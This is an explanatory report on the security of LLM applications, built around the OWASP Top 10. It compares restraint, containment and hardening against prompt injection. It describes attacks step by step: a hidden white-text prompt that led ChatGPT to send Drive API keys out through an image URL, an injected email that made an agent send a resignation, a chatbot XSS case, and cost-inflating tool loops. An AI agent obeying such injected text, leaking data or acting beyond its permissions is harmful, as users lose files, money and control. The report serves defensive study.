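# Can the security problems of LLM applications be solved before the applications are widely deployed?

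## The ten risks, what "solved" can mean, and how far deployment has gone

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, such as a support chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool that answers questions about a company's documents. Companies began to build many of these applications after chatbots became widely used in late 2022. Some of their security problems also occur in older software, but others are new and arise because a model follows instructions in ordinary language and may follow them no matter who wrote them.

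### An email assistant

An email assistant might be able to read a user's incoming mail, search the user's files and send messages from the user's account. When the user asks it to summarise the new mail and answer anything urgent, the application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a description of the available tools and the new messages into one text, which it sends to the model. The model may reply with the summary or with a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as look for a contract in the user's files. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Such an assistant is an agent, an LLM application in which the model chooses and takes actions over several steps.

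Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against its developer's intent. In the direct form, the user types the input. For example, an employee might word a request so that the assistant reveals the developer's instructions or sends a kind of message the developer meant to rule out. In the indirect form, the input is in something the model reads. Suppose a stranger sends the user a message that includes a request for the assistant to find and forward a certain document. When the user asks for the usual morning summary, the model reads the stranger's message along with the others. Because its instructions and the messages it reads reach it as a single stream of text, the model may treat the stranger's request as an instruction and forward the document. The user may see only an ordinary summary.

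The stranger's message is untrusted content: text or images that reach the model from someone who has no authority to instruct it. Such content need not be visible to the user, or even readable by a human. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, lists images, audio tracks, tool results and the model's stored memory among the places where an injection can sit. If the email assistant keeps notes in memory from one day to the next, an injection in those notes can affect every later session that reads them.

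### The OWASP list

The standard list of these problems is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, started it in spring 2023. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls collecting research papers, summarising them with ChatGPT, and asking it to draft a list in the format of OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who wrote the first web list, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams was encouraging, and OWASP approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

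Human contributors then took over, and nearly 500 experts joined. By OWASP's account, the team wrote up 43 distinct threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. The first full version, OWASP (2023), came out on 1 August 2023 and ranked prompt injection first. According to the project's introduction, the speed of adoption had already "outpaced the establishment of comprehensive security protocols".

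A second edition, labelled 2025, followed in November 2024, and the current one, OWASP (2026), came out on 3 August 2026. It has 122 pages, up from 46 (Citadelo, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat it as a baseline. Its ranking has always come from a vote among practitioners. In 2026 the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and a record of real incidents for the rest.

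| 2026 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model act against its developer's intent. | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it, through an answer, a log, a tool call or another channel. | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | The application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act alone than its task needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action. | 6 |
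| 4 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from an outside supplier is unsafe, or is not what it appears to be. | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with a model, or with data that it learns from or retrieves, so that it misbehaves. | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests use computing power without limit, which runs up costs, slows the service or lets an attacker copy the model. | 10 |
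| 7 | Misinformation | A wrong or unsupported output looks credible, and a person or a program acts on it. | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions, tool descriptions or policies that the application shows only to the model. | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search over stored documents let attackers steer what the model retrieves, or learn what the documents contain. | 8 |
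| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Software passes the model's output unchecked to a browser, database or other program, where it can run as code. | 5 |

The ninth entry concerns the retrieval store, a collection of documents that many applications search for relevant passages to add to the model's input. The search usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. An SC Media article produced with OWASP points out that if several customers share a store, one of them may be able to infer what is in another's documents even when the login controls work properly. OWASP lists this weakness separately from prompt injection because it can occur without any injected instruction.

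In practice, one incident can involve several of these risks. When the email assistant forwards the contract to the stranger, prompt injection leads to sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency makes this possible, because the assistant can send any file to any address without asking. Citadelo uses a similar tool to distinguish three kinds of excessive agency. A tool that summarises email only needs to read mail. If it can also send mail, it has excessive functionality. If it can send as any user, because it runs under its own powerful account instead of the user's, it has excessive permissions. If it sends without the user's confirmation, it has excessive autonomy. Our email assistant does need to send messages, so its developer cannot remove that function and must instead decide whose account the assistant uses, which addresses it may write to, and when a person has to approve.

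Prompt injection is the only entry that has held the same rank in all three editions. Unbounded Consumption climbed the most in 2026, from tenth to sixth. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that an agent may turn one request into dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model, outside services and new cloud workloads. An attacker can therefore run up a large bill at almost no cost, and limiting the number of requests will not prevent it. Excessive Agency rose three places, and this is one of the better supported moves on the list because the practitioners' vote and the incident record both favored it. Misinformation rose two places because of the incident record, although the practitioners' vote went against the move.

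Improper Output Handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code from AI coding assistants. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, and warned against concluding that output handling had become safe.

The OWASP list covers the model as a component inside an application. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers the model as an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems. Mend.io, a security vendor, suggests in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that firms sort their systems by whether each can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to. The email assistant calls tools and writes to other people's inboxes, so both lists apply to it. Many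 real incidents also fall under both lists, and OWASP advises developers to read the two together.

### Three meanings of "solved"

In the strictest sense, a security problem is solved when the flaw no longer exists. The usual comparison is with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which the attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. A carelessly written site includes this text in its own command, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A programmer who uses them everywhere does not need to guess which inputs are hostile.

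Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection looked like a fault that developers could largely avoid with enough care, but that this assumption proved false. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, said in the same article that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". For the email assistant, a strict solution would mean that no incoming message could redirect the model, whatever its wording.

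People also call a problem solved when attacks succeed so rarely that they are willing to bear the loss, as banks do with card fraud. This is the aim of hardening, which means training the model or adding filters around it so that attacks work less often. Hardening is measured by the attack success rate, but a low rate can mislead because attackers can try many times. If each malicious email has an independent probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% for a hundred emails and about 63% for a thousand. At that rate, sending one email to each of a million users of the same assistant would succeed around a thousand times.

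Real attempts are not independent. Copies of the same message tend to fail together, which helps the defender. An attacker who studies the failures and rewrites the message does better than the formula implies. Wilson thinks attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The tolerable success rate also depends on how much damage one success can do. A rate acceptable for an assistant that can only produce a bad summary may be far too high for one that can send out a client's files.

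Finally, a problem may count as solved when successful attacks can do little harm. Engineers achieve this through containment, which means using ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can reach or do. OWASP now gives containment priority. Its project leads, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), wrote "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and urged developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. The email assistant, for example, might open only files the user has selected for the task and need the user's approval before writing to a new address. The stranger's message could still mislead the model, but the contract would stay where it was. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the login software company FusionAuth, argues that this moves the problem to a layer that security teams control, because permissions can be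 deterministic even though the model is not.

Containment has drawbacks, and it leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains after all available protections are in place. Every approval step uses some of the time that the assistant was supposed to save. Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, objects that a system with little freedom to act is less able to find and repair its own faults. Permissions also don't prevent harm that occurs when the user acts on false information from the assistant. For example, a malicious email could lead the assistant to report that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the user could believe the report and pay without the software ever exceeding its permissions.

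A risk can be solved in one sense and remain open in another. A hard spending cap limits the bill from Unbounded Consumption, but the underlying flaw remains because anyone can still send expensive requests. For prompt injection, whether to deploy depends heavily on what "solved" means. Anyone who insists on eliminating the risk has to wait for a method that does not yet exist. If limiting the harm is enough, the decision can be made for each application by asking whether the limits are good enough and whether the product is still useful with them.

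### How far deployment has gone

The public adopted chatbots without waiting for any of this. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 1.2 billion by 2 November, up 200 million in two months, according to Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT by early December. These are one company's counts of its own product, so they give only a lower bound on the public's use of chatbots.

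AI use is much less widespread among firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. A working paper from the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis, as summarised by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter. Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. The 32% includes all workers at those firms, whether or not they use AI themselves.

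These figures cover AI in general, not just LLM applications. They also cannot show how fast adoption has grown since early 2025, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function, which includes far more uses (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Evidence on the deployment of agents with access to real systems is thinner still, and it is indirect. The Census figures for AI users include both firms whose staff draft letters with a chatbot and firms whose agents pay invoices. Jeremy London, a director of engineering at Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm by 2026, whereas most applications had been simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began. In a September announcement from OWASP (2026), Wilson also described a shift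 from models that generate content to agents that act. OpenAI gave its December user figures at a press briefing about expanding its personal agents. Mend.io claims that very few large companies have a reliable inventory of which of their AI components can act and what those components can access. Mend.io sells tools for making such inventories, and London's employer also sells security products, so both companies have an interest in these claims being believed. If Mend.io is right, however, many firms could not answer a survey about their agents accurately.

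It is too late to solve the security problems of chatbots before they are widely deployed. More than a billion people use one product every week, so developers can only improve protections on systems that are already running. Agents are in a different position. About four in five American firms were not yet using AI in any business function in the first half of 2026, so most of them had no agents of their own to restrict. Firms that do use AI also deploy agents one permission at a time. A company can let the email assistant read mail this year and withhold the file search. It can allow the search but require approval for every outgoing message, or only for messages to outsiders. It can make each of these decisions separately, even after the assistant is in daily use.

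## Three views: hold back, deploy within limits, or deploy and harden

A firm deciding whether its email assistant may search files or write to outsiders will get conflicting advice. Some security specialists would withhold these permissions wherever the firm could not tolerate a successful attack. Others would grant them within limits that still hold when an attacker fools the model. The companies that build the models would mostly grant them too, then keep making attacks harder. Almost everyone expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years, and most of the advice addresses it rather than the other nine risks on the OWASP list.

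### Hold back

The clearest official case for restraint comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In December 2025 it published a post by its technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C. The NCSC withholds most staff surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

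David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, attributes the flaw to the fact that a language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or label outside text as data, but both methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

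David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program with extensive privileges that a less privileged attacker tricks into misusing them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he regards a language model as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. For the email assistant, this means imagining that a stranger can search the user's files and send mail from the user's account. The developer can make that outcome less likely and reduce what the stranger could reach. If the remaining risk is too great for the system, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

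Many uses would pass this test. A tool that summarises published news can do little harm beyond producing a bad summary. An assistant that can move a client's money after reading a stranger's email might well fail the test. David C does not say how much risk is too much, so the organisation deploying the system has to decide, although its clients may bear the loss.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, was blunter in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), where he argued that a recent attack should make everybody "stop and really think before deploying any AI agents". The researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT when it had access to a user's Google Drive. He shared a document that looked like a company policy on meetings but contained a 300-word prompt in white, size-one text. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a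 meeting, the hidden prompt directed it to search the drive for API keys, which work as passwords between programs, and add them to the web address of an image. Fetching the image sent the keys to an outside server. Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

In October 2025 Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan explained why they did not expect a patch. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they describe the weaknesses of the usual repairs. An attacker can type the same markers that a developer puts around untrusted text, or claim a high rank if the developer ranks instructions by authority. Adding a second model gives the attacker another target, and a summary of a poisoned conversation still contains the injection. According to Evron, in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, the two describe a trilemma in which an agent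 can have only two of the three qualities "fast, smart, or secure".

Schneier has since softened his position somewhat. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that on one benchmark an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against its new model, Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against the previous version. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, repeated that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A commenter replied that the paper Schneier had linked did not prove that prevention is impossible, and that other model designs might do better. Even if Schneier is right about the general case, his newer statement supports caution about particular uses more than caution about all agents.

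Commercial advisers gave similar advice about AI browsers, web browsers with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* reports that in late 2025 three analysts at the research firm Gartner wrote that corporate security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". They worried about indirect prompt injection and stolen credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists risks that don't involve an attacker. An agent may book the wrong flights, confidential data may end up in the AI supplier's cloud, and employees may have the browser complete their security training for them. Solving prompt injection would therefore not address all of Gartner's objections, and the analysts expected that companies with little tolerance for risk might have to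 keep the block for longer.

The best argument for holding back is that attackers can't abuse a permission the firm never granted, even if their method is new. But the firm also loses the useful work the assistant would have done with that permission. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing each service separately. His objection applies more to Gartner's advice than to the NCSC's, since David C already asks for a judgement about each use.

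### Deploy within limits

Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 OWASP list, share much of David C's diagnosis. ReversingLabs paraphrases Wilson as saying that prompt injection is about as avoidable as death and taxes. But in SecureW2's *‘Be Water’* (2026), an interview about agent security, he warned against both freezing and charging in, two ways a fighter can lose a sparring match, and said security teams were doing both. In OWASP's September announcement, he proposed "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access, decide and do.

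Such limits are attractive because they do not depend on recognising an attack, whereas an attacker can rephrase a message until a filter lets it through. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, a breach becomes a minor event recorded in a log. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the software company Liquibase, added that something outside the model should verify the work of any agent that accesses live systems.

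Bargury has drawn the same lesson, although Schneier used his attack as a reason to pause. Bargury is chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, and when OWASP announced the new list he said that the work now is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". For example, his own attack needed a document from an outsider, access to the keys and a way to send them out, and it would have failed if any one of these had been missing. An application that refused to load images from unknown servers would have blocked the route it used to send out the keys.

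Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's related "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these properties in any session that does not require human approval. The email assistant has all three. To comply, its developer could let it read strangers' mail and search files but only save drafts for the user to check and send.

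Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at Pillar Security, recommended both ideas at a conference in June 2026, but only as ways to reduce damage. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports his warning that researchers have made attacks work with only two of the properties present. Limits can also backfire. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it. Fogel therefore wants monitoring and automatic stops that work as fast as the agents do, and credentials that expire quickly. Other researchers build the limits into the agent's architecture, so that ordinary code controls what untrusted text can influence. David C points to two 2025 papers on such designs,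 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

Larry Maccherone of Lumenize accepts the principle but fears that firms will respond by adding another gate or approval step. A reviewer can inspect a conventional program before release because it stays the same, but an agent generates new behaviour on every run, so nobody can approve all of it in advance. Maccherone would focus on noticing failures quickly, tracing their causes and letting the system adapt. His objection is reasonable when applied to approving an agent's actions one by one. It is weaker when applied to limiting which files the agent's credentials let it open, because that limit works without anyone predicting what the agent will try.

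### Deploy and harden

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 with an agent that can act on websites for the user. At the launch, Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, acknowledged the danger of prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reports that he cited further research and systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent could not use the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode meant to keep the user attentive while the agent worked on sensitive sites.

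Two months later, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to online scams, which persist even though people go on using email and the web. OpenAI hopes to manage prompt injection in the same way, by making attacks steadily harder and more expensive. It wants users eventually to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

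OpenAI trained a language model to write attacks so that it could find them before outsiders do. The model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the injection and tries again, several times. One successful attack used a malicious email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive the user's resignation instead.

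OpenAI uses attacks like this one to train new versions of the agent and to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It expects to stay ahead of criminals because it knows its own defences, has a great deal of computing power and can see the agent's reasoning, which it hides from outsiders.

By July 2026 OpenAI was including the attacker in training on a much larger scale. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its task. The second condition matters because a model could also resist attacks by refusing most requests. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which it called its most robust model to date. The company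 believes it has started a "flywheel for safety" in which each generation of models helps to protect the next.

Some evidence suggests that machines can now do this work. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks, but in OpenAI's later test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human testers. Even so, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) caution in *GPT-Red* that people may still find kinds of attack that the system misses, and write that "robustness remains far from solved".

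Anthropic has tied wider release to measured progress on security. It began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, in August 2025 and said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before general release, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. In November it opened the extension to everyone on its Max subscription, citing better resistance to prompt injection as a factor. Anthropic's internal attacker, allowed 100 attempts in each test environment, succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against the newest model with the improved safeguards.

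Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk" and called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". It did not say what rate would have been too high for release. In its 2026 user guidance, Anthropic still warns that browser use "carries inherent risks".

A practical advantage of hardening is that a supplier can send a more robust model to all its customers at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas in December 2025, whereas containment requires every firm to set its permissions well. Deployment also lets OpenAI copy the techniques it sees in real attacks and train against them.

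The Decoder rejects the comparison with scams. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can fix its model, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. Until there is a fix, The Decoder finds it hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents. The comparison also works better for money than for secrets, because a bank can refund a stolen payment but nobody can recall a document once a stranger has read it. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from wider use of their agents, so their judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable deserves more scrutiny than their admission that it exists.

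### Where the views overlap

The NCSC recommends containment as well as restraint. Its support for the OWASP position is useful because it doesn't sell security products, whereas Wilson, Fogel and Bargury all work for companies that do. David C tells developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model, and likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person.

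Under this rule, the email assistant could not search the user's files while handling a stranger's message, so the stranger could not obtain the contract. The assistant also could not look up the contract to answer a client's legitimate question. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C also recommends some hardening, such as marking outside text as data, and wants developers to log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries.

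OpenAI recommends deploying within limits. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to limit what a successful manipulation can do, as businesses do with customer service staff. A shop expects some customers to lie about refunds, so its software caps what an employee can pay out. Similarly, if ChatGPT's agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

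Anthropic combines all three approaches. During the Chrome pilot, it held back by blocking Claude from financial services sites. Its best result for Opus 5 also depends on limits. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, but only with a mode that scans incoming content and blocks dangerous actions.

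The disagreement is therefore mostly about which protection to rely on and what to do when nobody knows whether it is good enough. Suppose a law firm cannot tell how often an attack on its email assistant would work. David C's reasoning implies that the firm should withhold the file search if a leak would be intolerable. Wilson's approach implies narrowing the search until a leak would be tolerable. OpenAI released its Atlas agent with confirmation steps and has been improving it in use. Yet OpenAI advises users against telling an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed", which is close to what the user of our email assistant requests every morning.

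### Six questions on which they part

1. How many of the ten risks are still open? If ordinary engineering already deals with most of them, the case for holding back covers only those uses in which the remaining ones could do serious damage.

2. Can a model reliably separate instructions from data? David C doubts it, and Schneier thinks it impossible in general. A model that could do so would remove the main reason for restraint.

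3. Are measured attack success rates low enough? The case for hardening depends on this more than the others do. The answer turns on whether test attackers try as hard as real ones, and on how much a single success would cost.

4. Does containment leave a useful product? If the limits that stop a theft also stop the assistant from doing its job, deploying within limits becomes hard to distinguish from holding back.

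5. How much harm has occurred? Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP thinks this is because defenders work hard to stop it. Attackers may also have tried less than expected, or victims may not have noticed.

6. Will deployers act or wait? Limits protect only the firms that set them properly, and advice to hold back works only if firms follow it or someone can make them. Hardening asks less of firms because the supplier does most of the work. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which websites brought under control only after a decade of breaches.

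## Risks that ordinary security engineering can already handle

Four of the ten OWASP risks (improper output handling, unbounded consumption, supply chain and hidden context exposure) have fixes that mostly predate language models. Web developers have checked untrusted input for decades, and cloud customers already set spending limits. Applying the same methods to an LLM application takes work but doesn't require inventing anything new. The fixes still leave some risk, most of all in the supply chain.

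### Improper output handling

A model's reply is only text until a browser displays it, a database runs it as a query, or a shell runs it as a command. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined eight familiar web attacks in LLM applications, five of them from documented cases. They concluded that the model usually gives attackers a new route to an existing flaw in the software behind it, rather than creating the flaw.

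In one documented case, a crafted prompt made the DeepSeek chatbot write web page code. The chat site inserted the reply into the page as code, so the browser ran it, and it could read the token that kept the user logged in. The standard fix is output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in web code with harmless equivalents. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, and the browser then shows the code as text. The right encoding depends on the destination, because a character that is harmless on a web page may be dangerous in a database command. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* therefore advises developers to encode for each destination and to trust the model no more than any other user.

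Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe another case, in which a shop's support chatbot needed several such checks. Customers could ask the chatbot about an order. The model picked the order number out of the message and passed it to a lookup function, which returned the record without checking who was asking. Order numbers followed a predictable six-digit pattern, so an outsider could try one after another. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details.

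A safe version of this lookup would take four steps, all in ordinary code:

1. The code accepts only a value that has the form of an order number. If the model passes a sentence or a database command instead, the lookup stops.
2. The code puts the order number and the customer number into a fixed, parameterised query, such as `SELECT status, address FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`.
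3. The code takes the customer's identity from the login session and never from the model. A request for someone else's order returns nothing.
4. The page encodes the chatbot's reply before displaying it.

The third step, the ownership check, matters most in this case because it alone keeps the stranger's address private. A guessed order number has the right form, so it would pass the first step, and the second would deliver it safely to the database. With the ownership check in place, an attacker who has completely fooled the model can make it request any order but will see only his own orders.

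A fixed query suits a chatbot with a narrow job, but some products let the model write the whole query so that a manager can ask any question about sales. Parameterised queries are not enough there, because the model chooses the command as well as the values. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a program that analyses each query and rejects destructive operations. These measures stop the model from deleting records, but a permitted query can still return data that the manager should not see, so the database also has to enforce each user's access rights.

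Shells are even harder to secure. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers never to run model output automatically in a shell, but coding agents are useful largely because they run commands. Their developers can limit what those commands can access, which addresses excessive agency more than output handling.

The number of destinations is also growing. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry now covers terminals that execute control sequences hidden in text, and programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a reply. Michael Bargury's attack on ChatGPT used this automatic loading to send out stolen keys. Each new destination needs its own check, and a developer who forgets one leaves a vulnerability.

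### Unbounded consumption

Model suppliers commonly charge by the token, and an agent usually resends the accumulated conversation each time it calls the model. Whatever a tool returned at the first step therefore costs money again at every later step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the first input contains *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* more, then *N* calls to the model use

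*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

input tokens. The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

Suppose the email assistant starts with 2,000 tokens and each tool result adds 1,000. An ordinary morning summary takes five model calls and 20,000 input tokens, which cost six cents at an assumed price of $3 per million. Suppose a malicious email then makes the assistant keep looking up items until it has called the model 200 times. The same request now uses 20.3 million input tokens and costs about $61, roughly a thousand times as much for 40 times as many calls.

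Limits in the surrounding code can stop the loop much earlier. The figures below are for code that checks the limit before each call, and they leave out the cost of the model's replies.

| Limit on one request | Model calls made | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, normal task | 5 | 20,000 | $0.06 |
| None, attack | 200 | 20,300,000 | $60.90 |
| At most 20 model calls | 20 | 230,000 | $0.69 |
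| Budget of 100,000 tokens | 12 | 90,000 | $0.27 |
| Spending cap of $1 | 24 | 324,000 | $0.97 |

Capping the length of each reply would help little here, because all 200 replies could be short. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes such attacks, in which the agent completes its task correctly but only after a long chain of tool calls.

Some agents can also start other agents, so developers need to set a recursion limit for them. If every agent starts three more, and this continues for five generations, a single request produces 364 agents. If each agent makes five model calls, the total is 1,820 calls. A limit of two generations reduces this to 13 agents and 65 calls.

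Zhang and colleagues measured such attacks on real models by having a tool return padded results and encourage the agent to continue. The most expensive session cost $3.40, while no ordinary session in the comparison cost more than 2.5 cents. They then changed the program that runs the agent to limit the size of the input, how fast it grows, the number of tool calls and total spending. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped all of them. Replayed attacks cannot adapt, so the researchers also designed sequences to stay below the growth limit. The other limits stopped those, at a cost of at most 10.5 cents.

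A counter also works against attacks that contain nothing suspicious. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious customer of a business software service who can add a tool to the service's agent. The customer asks the agent to confirm that some background process has finished, and the tool truthfully reports that it has not, so a filter looking for false or hostile text would have little to find. In one task, the agent went from five tool calls to 200 and stopped only because it reached its 200-step limit. It still did the work the customer had originally requested.

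A limit that only counts steps or spending can stop long legitimate tasks as well as long attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a fixed limit on consecutive tool steps interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed eight to twelve steps. With a fixed budget of ten cents, the agent finished only 13 of 24 longer tasks. It finished 22 when the software could release up to 16 cents after verifying progress, although some of that improvement may have come from the larger budget. Shortening old tool results did less damage than deleting them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 10 or 11 of 12 cases with shortened results, depending on the supplier, and in 2 of 12 with deleted results.

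An attacker can also run up the bill by sending many requests that each stay under the limit. With a $1 cap per request, a thousand malicious requests can still cost nearly $1,000. The firm can cap total spending, but an attacker who uses up that budget then stops the service for everyone. Quotas for each customer make the budget harder to exhaust, and most firms would prefer a temporary outage to an unlimited bill.

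Quotas are less effective against model copying, in which an attacker trains another model on the original model's replies to a large number of queries. SC Media lists this as a harm of unbounded consumption. If the attacker needs a million replies and the supplier allows each account 1,000 queries a day, one account would take almost three years, but a hundred accounts would take ten days. A spending cap offers no protection if the attacker pays for every query. Short of refusing to serve customers, the supplier can mainly make copying slower and more expensive.

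### Supply chain

An LLM application uses components from many outside suppliers. Besides ordinary software packages, these can include models, training data and adapters, which are small files that adjust a model's behaviour (SC Media). Developers can protect themselves with methods they already use for other software.

A developer pins a component by recording the exact version the application uses, ideally with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the component's contents. The application then won't use a newer release until the developer changes the record. A digital signature lets the developer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

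Many models come as pickle files, Python's standard format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run almost any operation when a program loads it. *PickleBall* (2025) contrasts pickle with safetensors, a format that stores only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Loading a safetensors file does not run hidden code, but the weights may still contain a backdoor.

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* also recommends a signed, up-to-date inventory of components, known as a software bill of materials. A firm can use the inventory to identify which systems to repair after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one.

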